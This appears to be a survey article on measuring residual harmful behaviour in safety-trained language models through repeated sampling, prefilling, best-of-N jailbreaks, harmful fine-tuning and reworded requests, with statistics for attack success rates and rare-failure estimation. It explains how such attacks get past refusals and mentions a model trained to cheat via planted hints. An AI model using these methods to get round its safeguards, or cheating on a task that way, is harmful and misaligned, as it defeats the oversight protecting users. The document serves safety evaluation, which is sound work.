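# Worst-case elicitation as the measure of residual harmful behaviour after safety training

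## Why a model that refuses may still be able to do harm

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing (pre-training), then use safety training to teach it to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave acceptably. In worst-case elicitation, an evaluator with a stated budget and level of access looks for the most harmful behaviour the finished model can still produce, instead of noting its response to a single request.

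The two kinds of test can give very different results. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta that anyone can download. When they took one fixed answer per request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When they drew 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. They did not alter the model or disguise the requests for the second count.

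### From probabilities to an answer

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and whatever it has written so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one, the program appends it, and the computation starts again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of the steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\; \cdots\; p(y_n \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1})$$

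The output distribution is the set of these probabilities for all the answers the model could give to one prompt. Training fixes the distribution, but the decoding rule determines which part of it a user sees. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so it gives one answer per prompt. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a temperature $T$. Each $p_i$ becomes $p_i^{1/T}$, rescaled so that the total is 1. A low temperature widens the gap between the most probable token and the rest, and a high one narrows it. Many services also exclude less probable tokens before drawing. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the two common ways to do this. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than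 a chosen threshold.

Suppose a user asks a model for something harmful, and the first token of the answer is either "I" or "Sure". The first token is "I" with probability 0.99, and the model then refuses. It is "Sure" with probability 0.01. If the first token is "Sure", the model gives the harmful content with probability 0.8 and something harmless with probability 0.2.

| Path | Sampling, T = 1 | Sampling, T = 0.5 | Greedy |
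|---|---|---|---|
| "I", then a refusal | 0.990 | 0.9999 | 1 |
| "Sure", then the harmful content | 0.008 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| "Sure", then something harmless | 0.002 | 0.000006 | 0 |

With greedy decoding, the model refuses every time. At temperature 1, about one answer in 125 is harmful, and at temperature 0.5, about one in 10,000. Nucleus sampling with a share of 0.95 would remove "Sure" from the candidate tokens and so hide the harmful path. The per-query risk, which is the chance that one sampled answer to a given prompt is harmful, therefore depends on both the model and its decoding settings. Once an answer begins with "Sure", the harmful continuation is the most likely one, and even greedy decoding would produce it.

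(In practice greedy decoding is not perfectly repeatable. Rounding in parallel hardware can flip two nearly equal tokens, and the outcome can depend on which other users' requests the server is processing. Joshi and colleagues cite repeated temperature-0 runs whose task accuracy varied by double-digit percentages.)

### Safety training and the usual test of it

Safety training usually combines several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own answers, a second model scores them according to human preferences, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

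Researchers test safety training by putting a set of harmful requests to the model, collecting one answer to each, and having a judge (a person, a rule or another model) decide which answers are harmful. They report the share of refusals or the share of harmful answers. By this measure, safety training works very well. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) used 330 requests in 11 categories, with GPT-4 as the judge. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them and the safety-trained version to none. For Google's Gemma-7B, the figure fell from 85.4% to 2.1%.

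*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports the same design and weaknesses across the field. The common test sets hold only 100 to 500 requests. If 75 of 150 attempts succeed, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Evaluations usually produce the single answer by greedy decoding, which chat services mostly do not use, and the model in the table above would get a perfect score on such a test.

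### The reweighting view

Whether that matters depends on what safety training does to the harmful answers. On the reweighting view, it mostly shifts probability among behaviours the model already had and removes few of them. Part of the appeal of this view comes from the mathematics of a standard training objective. Reinforcement learning for language models often maximises a reward $r$ minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. When the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, the exact solution is

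$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a positive factor. If an answer scores $10\beta$ below the refusals, its probability relative to theirs falls by a factor of about 22,000 but never reaches zero. Real training only approximates this optimum, so the formula motivates the view but does not prove it. A nonzero probability also means little by itself because, as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, any language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability. The view is meaningful only if the suppressed answers are likely enough to appear in a realistic number of tries.

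The best-known evidence on reach comes from mathematics and coding, not from safety. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. (ASR@N, the attack success rate at N attempts, is the same measure with "harmful" in place of "correct".) The trained models solved more problems with one try, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems at $k = 128$. Lucky guessing does not seem to explain this. When Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to the 25 hardest school-maths problems it had solved, they found at least one sound derivation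 for 24. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, though that check covered only two problems.

Later results are mostly consistent with this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) isolated 29 problems that a small base model got wrong under greedy decoding and the trained model got right. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from, and attributed most of the gains to finishing within the length limit and answering correctly more reliably. Problems that the base model had failed in all eight tries accounted for at most 2.1 percentage points of the gains, after subtracting the reverse cases.

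All this concerns making good answers likelier, and safety training has to make bad ones rarer, so the parallel is loose. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, addressed the safety case directly, in theory. They write the model's distribution as a mixture of an ill-behaved part with weight $\alpha$ and a well-behaved part with weight $1-\alpha$. A prompt $s$ then acts as evidence about which part is speaking, and by Bayes' rule the odds become

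$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

where $P_-$ and $P_+$ are the probabilities that the two parts give to the prompt. If each further sentence typical of the ill-behaved part adds at least $\beta$ to the logarithm of that ratio on average ($\beta$ here is a new constant, not the penalty weight above), a long enough prompt makes the ill-behaved part dominate, however small $\alpha$ was. The arithmetic is unkind to the defender. With $\alpha$ at one in a million and $\beta = 1$, about 14 sentences bring the odds to even. Cutting $\alpha$ another thousandfold costs the attacker only seven more.

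The theorem assumes that the two parts remain distinguishable at every length and that the ill-behaved part is bad on average, not merely mixed. If the gap per sentence shrinks as the text grows, the guarantee no longer holds. Wolf and colleagues measured the relevant quantities on Meta's LLaMA models and saw prompted models converge on the ill-behaved part, as the theory predicts. They also saw preliminary signs that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes the ill-behaved part *more* distinguishable, which would shorten the prompt an attacker needs.

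Qi and colleagues studied where in an answer safety training acts. They measured the KL divergence between the safety-trained and base models at each token of a set of harmful answers, and found that it was large over the first few tokens and small afterwards. Training had changed how the models began an answer and left most of what followed alone. Two further experiments fit this. When they forced base models, which had no safety training, to open with a short apology and refusal, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. When they supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer to the safety-trained models (prefilling), the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

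A model that refuses may still be able to do harm, plausibly because its training includes few answers that start out harmful and then turn into a refusal. People who write training examples do not naturally write such answers. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the reward has almost none to correct.

### Evidence against it

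The reweighting view makes two claims, that training adds little and that it removes little. Most of the published disagreement is about the first.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, report that prolonged reinforcement learning finds strategies the base model does not produce however often they sample it. An NVIDIA report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes prolonged training that took about 16,000 GPU-hours on a model of only 1.5 billion parameters. The training periodically replaced the reference model with a newer copy, so the permitted drift from the original accumulated. Average gains were 14.7 percentage points on mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles. In an even clearer case, from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model that fully solved none of a family of synthetic problems in 128 tries solved all of them after staged training.

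These results and those of Yue and colleagues can both be right. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what pre-training had covered. On problems of 2 to 10 operations, the pre-training range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but did not change pass@128. When they trained on problems of 11 to 14 operations, just past that range, pass@128 rose by as much as 42 percentage points on the harder problems. New ability appeared at the edge of what the model could already do, which may explain why it shows up on puzzles but hardly at all on standard mathematics.

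The second claim matters more for safety, but the evidence for it is thinner. Yue and colleagues themselves found that, after training, the model had no successes on some problems the base model had occasionally solved. Reinforcement learning can evidently make a behaviour too rare to elicit in practice, even by accident. How deeply training suppresses a behaviour also depends on the method. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of preference training suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of the answer nearly three times as much as the standard form, and made prefilling less effective. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026), He, Jiang and colleagues taught a 20-billion-parameter model to cheat by following planted hints, then tried to train the habit out. Its cheating rate fell from 70.3% to 44.7% with one method, 5.9%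 with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 2.0% with a method that made the model recover from half-finished bad answers.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters to zero. This sharply reduced the model's harmful answers under attack and left most other abilities largely intact, but a little fine-tuning on harmful examples largely brought the harmful answers back. In models without safety training, they could not separate harmful answers from other abilities nearly as well. Safety training therefore seems to reorganise how a model produces harmful text, not just change the odds at the first token, although Orgad and colleagues concede that they cannot fully separate its effect from that of additional training in general.

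### What a partly true view means for testing

My reading of this evidence would be too neat if it were "suppressed, not removed".

Safety training partly removes a model's ability to produce harmful output and partly makes the model less likely to use the ability that remains. The balance varies with the model, the request and the training method. A single refusal under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next token, doesn't show whether the ability was removed or only suppressed.

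The five models that Angell and colleagues sampled differed widely in how often repeated sampling produced a harmful answer. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of requests harmfully. With 10,000 samples per request, they gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% and 63.9% of requests. Olmo-3-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, went from 0.3% to 17.9%. Sampling on that scale found no harmful answers from Olmo to more than four-fifths of the requests, but it can't show whether training removed those answers or only made them less likely. These rates also depend heavily on the judge that decides which answers are harmful. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), 100 answers to each of 50 requests gave a success rate of 50%, 80% or 100% depending on the judge, and the highest figure included incoherent text that only lacked a refusal phrase.

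Testers have to measure how deeply safety training has suppressed harmful behaviour in each model, because they cannot infer this from the training method alone. Since every answer has some chance of appearing, the result means little unless the tester also reports the number of tries. The findings on prolonged reinforcement learning show that testers cannot assume a model's abilities are limited to those of its base model, so they have to test after the last stage of training.

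### Three meanings of "worst case"

Let $r_\theta(x)$ be the per-query risk of a model with weights $\theta$ on prompt $x$. People use "worst case" to mean three different searches involving this quantity.

One way to search for harmful behaviour is to hold the prompt and the model fixed and check whether a harmful answer appears in N samples, or whether one exists above some probability threshold. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues frame this as whether any path from the root of the tree of possible token sequences ends in an unsafe answer. With $k$ options at each of 200 tokens, there are $k^{200}$ paths, which is too many to check exhaustively.

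Another search varies the prompt to find the $x$ that makes $r_\theta(x)$ largest. This is the worst case in the theorem of Wolf and colleagues, and the one that most work on jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals) studies. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request could shift its per-query risk by several orders of magnitude, so changing the risk does not take a skilled attacker. Prefilling falls between these two searches because it leaves the request unchanged but starts the model partway through a chosen response.

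The last search varies the weights $\theta$ themselves, by training the model further. Qi and colleagues raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% with only six small updates on harmful examples. Anyone can run this search on an open-weight model, because anyone can download and modify the weights. Users reach a hosted model only through its developer's service, so they normally can't run this search unless the developer sells fine-tuning or loses control of the weights.

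## How harmful answers accumulate over repeated attempts

The simplest way to look for a model's worst answer is to send it the same request many times. Let $p$ be the per-query risk of that request. If the answers are independent, all $N$ of them are harmless with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each attempt independently has a small probability $p$ of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in $N$ attempts is close to $1-e^{-pN}$, which depends only on $pN$. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 per attempt, that chance is 9.5% in 100 attempts, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in 3,000.

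Researchers usually report the average over a set of $K$ requests, each with its own risk $p_i$. This average is the attack success rate, ASR@N:

$$\text{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right]$$

Despite the name, the formula does not require an attack. It applies equally to a user who keeps asking for another answer.

### What a clean record proves

A tester does not know $p$ and has to infer it from samples. Suppose $n$ answers to one request contain nothing harmful. A model with risk $p$ would produce such a clean record with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives the largest risk that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

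$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this result the rule of three, and the 3 comes from $\ln 20 \approx 3$. One harmless answer rules out only risks above 95%. Five harmless answers lower that limit to 45%, 100 lower it to about 3%, and 10,000 lower it to 0.03%.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) give the general version in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*. If $S$ of the $n$ answers are harmful, the upper limit on $p$ is the 95% quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters $S+1$ and $n-S$. When $S=0$, this reduces to the formula above. For graded scores, they also give a much looser limit on how often an answer scores above some threshold. After 10,000 samples with no score above the threshold, that limit is still 1.2%, about 40 times the limit for a yes-or-no verdict.

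These limits hold for one request at a time. To be 95% confident that they hold for all 313 clean requests at once, a tester needs to set each limit at about $8.7/n$.

A 0.03% risk of a harmful answer per query is high for a popular service. As Angell and colleagues point out, a service that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk, will give one harmful answer a day on average. At a risk of 0.03%, it would give 300. Showing by plain sampling that a single request's risk is below one in a million takes about three million answers, none of them harmful, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which estimates the probability of rare events from far fewer samples.

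If some answers are harmful, the tester can estimate the success rate for any $N$ up to $n$ without assuming anything about $p$. With $c$ harmful answers among $n$, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of $N$ answers that contain at least one of them:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{N}\Big/\binom{n}{N}$$

Three harmful answers in 10,000, for instance, imply a 27% chance of at least one in 1,000 tries.

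### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues took 313 undisguised requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and sampled 10,000 answers to each at temperature 1, for a total of 3.13 million answers per model. A small language model trained for judging scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
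|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The increase is sixfold for the weakest model and sixtyfold for Olmo-3-7B. Some of it comes from the change in decoding rule, since even a single answer drawn at temperature 1 can differ from the greedy one. But the share of requests with at least one harmful answer kept rising as the number of samples grew, and only repeated sampling explains that further rise.

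The ranking of the models also depended on the number of samples. At first Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it gave them to more. For any single request, the model with the higher $p$ is worse at every $N$, but the ranking over a set of requests can reverse if $p$ is distributed differently across them for each model. Qwen2.5-7B probably has more requests that produce a harmful answer within a few hundred samples, and Llama-3.1-8B has more that need thousands.

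With this many attempts, the results also depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a completely safe model will appear to fail on 63% of requests after 10,000 attempts at each. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* does not establish how many of the extra successes under repeated sampling are real and how many are incoherent text that the judge counts as harmful, although its informal manual check still found harmful answers to 42% of the requests.

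### Small samples

Few evaluators can collect 10,000 answers per request, so it is useful to know what a small sample can reveal. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws), for a total of 70,080 answers. A judge classified each answer as a refusal, partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts produced answers in more than one category.

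Some of that variation appeared even without sampling. At temperature 0, five runs gave conflicting verdicts on 5% to 12% of prompts, which Larsen attributes to hardware rounding. At temperature 1, the range was 13% to 24%. More variation did not mean more compliance on average. Llama-3.1-8B complied least often at temperature 1, in 3.0% of its answers, possibly because they were less coherent.

A change of verdict is not always a safety failure, because it can be a move from a refusal to a partial answer. A prompt was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers received the same verdict, and many of the unstable prompts were borderline. Llama-3.1-8B was unstable on 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material and on none of the 15 about self-harm.

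A single answer agreed with the verdict from all the samples 92.4% of the time. Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, which raises agreement above 97%. This is sensible for finding out how a model usually responds, but three samples are almost useless for finding rare failures, because three refusals in a row are compatible with a per-query risk as high as 63%.

### Knowledge that returns when a model is sampled

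Unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, has the same problem as safety training. Evaluators have mostly used greedy decoding, so they have checked only one answer per question. Scholten and colleagues found that models that passed such tests produced most or all of the supposedly deleted information when sampled.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turned this into a measure. They score each of $k$ sampled answers from 0 to 1 by how much of the deleted information it contains, and take the expected value of the highest score:

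$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\right]$$

If the scores are only 0 or 1, this is the same as ASR@N. On three standard benchmarks, leakage rose sharply with $k$ for almost all unlearning methods. The mechanism resembles that of safety training, where most of the change is in the first few tokens. Once sampling picks a suppressed first token, the model generates the rest of the deleted content with high confidence.

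One test question, based on a news story, was which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. Three unlearned models gave irrelevant text under greedy decoding, but each produced the correct number, 669, at least once in 64 samples. The comparison model, retrained without the articles, also produced 669, presumably by guessing a number close to 666. The highest score across many samples can reflect lucky guesses as well as memory, so a leakage score should be compared with the score of a model that never saw the data.

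The order of the unlearning methods stayed mostly the same as $k$ grew, unlike the safety rankings of Angell and colleagues. Greedy decoding badly understated how much each method leaked, but it showed fairly well which leaked least.

Scholten and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training the model to vary its answers less on questions about the deleted material, so that sampled answers would seldom differ from the greedy one. Reisizadeh and colleagues object that good unlearning should keep the variety and remove only the sensitive content. Their method samples answers from the model during training, picks the most revealing ones and trains against them. On a benchmark of question–answer pairs, it reduced leakage to almost zero over 128 samples. By the rule of three, even zero leaks in 128 samples would be consistent with a risk of up to 2.3% per answer.

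### Why growth slows across a set of requests

For a single request, the chance that all $N$ answers are harmless shrinks exponentially with $N$. The average of this chance over many requests shrinks much more slowly, because the requests most likely to produce harmful answers usually do so early, and the average then depends mostly on requests that rarely do.

Two hypothetical models each have an average risk of about 1% of giving a harmful answer. The first has a 1% risk on every request. The second has a 2% risk on half the requests and a 1 in 100,000 risk on the other half.

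| Attempts | Same risk on every request | Risk concentrated in half the requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 55% |

The two models would produce the same number of harmful answers in ordinary use if users sent all the requests equally often. But the second model is far safer on half the requests when someone repeats a request until they get a harmful answer. The average rate per answer and ASR@N therefore can't replace each other.

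Real sets of requests contain a whole range of risks. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack that makes small random changes to a request on every attempt and keeps going until one succeeds. Over a wide range of models, the results fitted a power law,

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N) = aN^{-b}$$

When ASR@N is close to 1, the left side is nearly equal to the share of requests on which the attack has not yet succeeded. The fit could forecast the attack's success from a tenth of the samples.

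Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained where the power law comes from in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They confirmed that success on each of 159 harmful requests follows the exponential formula. They also proved that the average follows a power law with exponent $b$ if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of requests with risk $p$ behaves like $p^{\,b-1}$ near zero. This is because the requests that have not yet succeeded after $N$ attempts are mostly those with a risk below about $1/N$, and under that density their share is proportional to $N^{-b}$.

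This also explains an exception in the earlier data, Llama 3 8B, whose remaining share fell faster than any power law. The attack broke every request within the sample limit, so the set contained no group of very hard requests to slow the average decline.

### Predicting thousands of attempts from a hundred

If the distribution of risks determines the curve, a tester can estimate the distribution from a small sample and calculate the rest. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, do this with a method called SABER. They assume that the risks follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. The expected share of requests still unbroken after $N$ attempts is then

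$$1-\text{ASR@}N = \mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^N\right] = \frac{\int_0^1 p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta+N-1}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}\,dp} = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers. For large $N$ the last fraction approaches $N^{-\alpha}$, so

$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

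Dividing this by the same expression for a smaller number of attempts $n$ cancels the constant and leaves an estimator that needs only $\alpha$ and one measured value:

$$\widehat{\text{ASR@}N} = 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose 60% of requests break within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4. Going to 10,000 attempts multiplies the unbroken 40% by $0.01^{0.4}$, or about 0.16, which leaves 6.3% unbroken and an ASR of about 94%. If $\alpha$ were 0.35 or 0.45, the ASR would be 92% or 95%. With $\alpha$ at 0.4, reaching an ASR of 95% takes about 18,000 attempts, and reaching 99% takes about a million.

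Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of requests still unbroken by $10^{-\alpha}$. When $\alpha$ is small, the broken share grows slowly, because many requests have risks close to zero. In one passage, Feng and colleagues describe a small $\alpha$ as a sign of rapid growth, but their formula gives the opposite. The curve that Reisizadeh and colleagues fit to leakage, $1-(1-L_1)k^{-\gamma}$, is the same estimator with the measured value taken at a single sample.

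Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 requests, using combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. They ran 10,000 attempts on each request to establish the true rates, then predicted ASR@1000 from 100 attempts. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious alternative of inserting each request's observed rate into $1-(1-p)^N$. Those figures are in the abstract and match the detailed results, but the introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66.

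The obvious method does badly because it treats every request with no successes as unbreakable. A request with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt has a 90% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts. The obvious method then predicts a zero chance of success in 1,000 attempts, when the true chance is 63%. For the random-change attack on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the true ASR@1000 under one judge was 92.6%. The obvious method predicted 77.2% and SABER predicted 89.4%.

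The same experiments show why a single-attempt test can misidentify the more dangerous attack. ADV-LLM, an attack in which a trained model writes text to append to the request, had a higher success rate than the random-change attack on the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and at 1,000 their success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. The fitted parameters put the average first-attempt success rates at roughly 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for the random changes. But $\alpha$ was only 0.16 for ADV-LLM, compared with 0.37 for the random changes, because ADV-LLM often either worked at once or hardly ever worked on a given request.

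Testers with a limited budget also have to choose between more requests and more attempts on each. With the total number of attempts held roughly constant, ten attempts on each of 80 requests gave an average error of 3.0 points, while twenty on each of 40 and five on each of 159 gave about 3.4 to 3.5 points. The differences are small, but they suggest that making more attempts on each request helps little when the aim is to estimate the whole distribution.

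### How far the Beta distribution can be trusted

The Beta distribution is a convenient assumption, but a language model's risks need not follow it. In tests by Feng and colleagues, it fitted acceptably in nine of 12 combinations. It also implies that every request eventually gets a harmful answer if it is repeated enough times. If a fraction $\pi$ of requests has a risk of exactly zero, ASR@N instead levels off at $1-\pi$. Olmo-3-7B's ASR of 17.9% after 10,000 samples is compatible with either such a plateau or slow growth over millions more samples.

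Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, makes the more basic objection that there is no fixed exponent to estimate. He models each request's resistance as two barriers, one fixed for the request and one that varies with each random change to it. The chance of a harmful answer falls exponentially with their total height. The logarithm of a request's average risk is then roughly normally distributed across requests. This distribution has fewer extremely resistant requests than a power law requires, so the exponent keeps rising as $N$ grows.

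His measurements support this. In attacks with up to 10,000 random changes per request, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at a few hundred, with no sign of levelling off. He fitted both laws to the first 100 attempts on 400 requests and extrapolated to 10,000. On two Qwen2.5 models, his law's predictions of the share of unbroken requests were off by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta law's by factors of 1.7 and 1.9.

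If the exponent rises, a forecast that holds it fixed overestimates how many requests stay unbroken, which makes the model look safer than it is. Feng and colleagues also found that SABER's remaining errors were more often underestimates of ASR@N than overestimates. In the worked example, half as many unbroken requests would mean an ASR of 97% at 10,000 attempts instead of 94%. SABER is still a large improvement on the obvious method for a tenfold extrapolation, but a hundredfold extrapolation should carry a wide margin of error. Biroli's evidence is limited to models with at most 9 billion parameters, and most of his random changes were noise added to the model's internal representation of the request, which someone typing into a chat window could not reproduce. A smaller check that changed the request's characters gave the same structure.

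### When growth becomes exponential

All these laws have slow growth because some requests have risks near zero. A strong enough attack could remove that group. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, compared plain harmful requests with requests that carried a specially constructed string of tokens, an attack they call prompt injection. On plain requests the unbroken share fell as a power of the number of samples $k$. With the injected string it fell as

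$$1-\text{ASR@}k \sim C\,k^{-\nu}e^{-\mu k}$$

The exponential factor appears when even the safest request has some minimum risk $p_{\min}$ per sample, with $e^{-\mu}=1-p_{\min}$, so that every request eventually breaks under repeated sampling. With a minimum risk of 1%, the factor cuts the share of requests still unbroken after 1,000 samples to about 0.004% of what the power law would leave.

Under attack, the small Llama-3.2-3B clearly departed from the power law, but a much stronger model, which Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5, still followed it. They conclude that the outcome depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. That fits their theory, but two models are little evidence for a general rule.

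Biroli offers a less alarming explanation for exponential growth. Once every request in a finite set except the hardest has almost certainly drawn a harmful answer, only the hardest one affects the curve, and the curve for a single request is always exponential. The exponential phase would then reflect the size of the test set rather than the model being tested. When he drew smaller sets from his 400 requests to check this, the exponential phase began later for larger sets. For Qwen2.5-3B, it began at around 100 attempts with a lenient judge. It had not begun by 10,000 with a strict judge, and his model predicts it would begin at about 20,000.

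The two explanations are compatible, and the exception that Schaeffer and colleagues explained fits either. But Biroli tested random changes and says his model does not cover attacks that search step by step for an effective string. Nobody in this exchange has shown that the exponential phase under injection also recedes as the set of requests grows. Until someone does, a tester who sees that phase cannot tell whether the attack has given every request some minimum risk or the test set has too few hard requests.

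### Dependent attempts and changing requests

Each of these forecasts assumes that attempts are independent, but often they are not. If an evaluator draws several answers to each random rewording, those answers all depend on how effective that rewording happens to be, and Biroli found diminishing returns from drawing more of them. A hundred rewordings with 100 answers each can therefore be much less likely to produce a harmful answer than 10,000 independent attempts. The formula $1-(1-p)^N$ also doesn't account for users who raise $p$ by learning from each refusal, or for services that limit $N$ by suspending accounts after repeated refusals.

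How quickly the risk accumulates also depends on who makes the attempts. The slow power law applies when one person repeats one request, so a developer worried about a persistent individual needs that formula. A developer who wants to know whether anything harmful will happen in a day's traffic needs a different one. Feng and colleagues show that if each of $N$ attempts is a new request drawn at random from the whole set, the chance of at least one harmful answer is $1-(1-\bar p)^N$, where $\bar p$ is the average risk. This chance approaches 1 exponentially as $N$ grows.

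The other assumption is that the requests stay fixed. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted parameters describe one set of requests under one attack and may change with either. The innocent rewordings that Angell and colleagues tested can be enough to change those parameters. The language model Grok-3 wrote 25 rewordings for each of 309 requests. For one request about belittling someone because of their gender, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated risk of a harmful answer per try was 1.4 in 10 million with the original wording and 1.4 in 1,000 with the worst rewording. An even chance of a harmful answer takes about five million tries with the original wording and about 500 with the worst rewording.

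## Estimating failures too rare to sample

If a request has a 1 in 10,000 risk of a harmful answer, 500 samples will contain one only about 5% of the time, and otherwise the estimate is zero. When a harmful answer does turn up, the estimate is at least 1 in 500, which is 20 times too high, so no set of 500 samples can give roughly the right figure. For $n$ samples and a small per-query risk $r$, the standard error of a direct estimate is about $1/\sqrt{nr}$ times the risk. Reducing the standard error to 10% of a 1 in 10,000 risk takes a million samples for one request. Forecasts such as SABER avoid the problem by describing a whole set of requests, but they do not give the risk of any single request.

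### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester makes a deliberately unsafe version of the model, draws answers from it and has a judge decide which are harmful. The unsafe version produces harmful answers far more often than the original model does, so the tester weights each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

Let $p(y \mid x)$ and $q(y \mid x)$ be the probabilities that the original and unsafe models give to answer $y$, and let $h(y)$ be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. With $n$ answers drawn from the unsafe model, the estimate of the per-query risk is

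$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(y_i)\,\frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}$$

Each probability is the product of the answer's token probabilities, so a tester who can see those can compute both probabilities for any answer, whichever model generated it.

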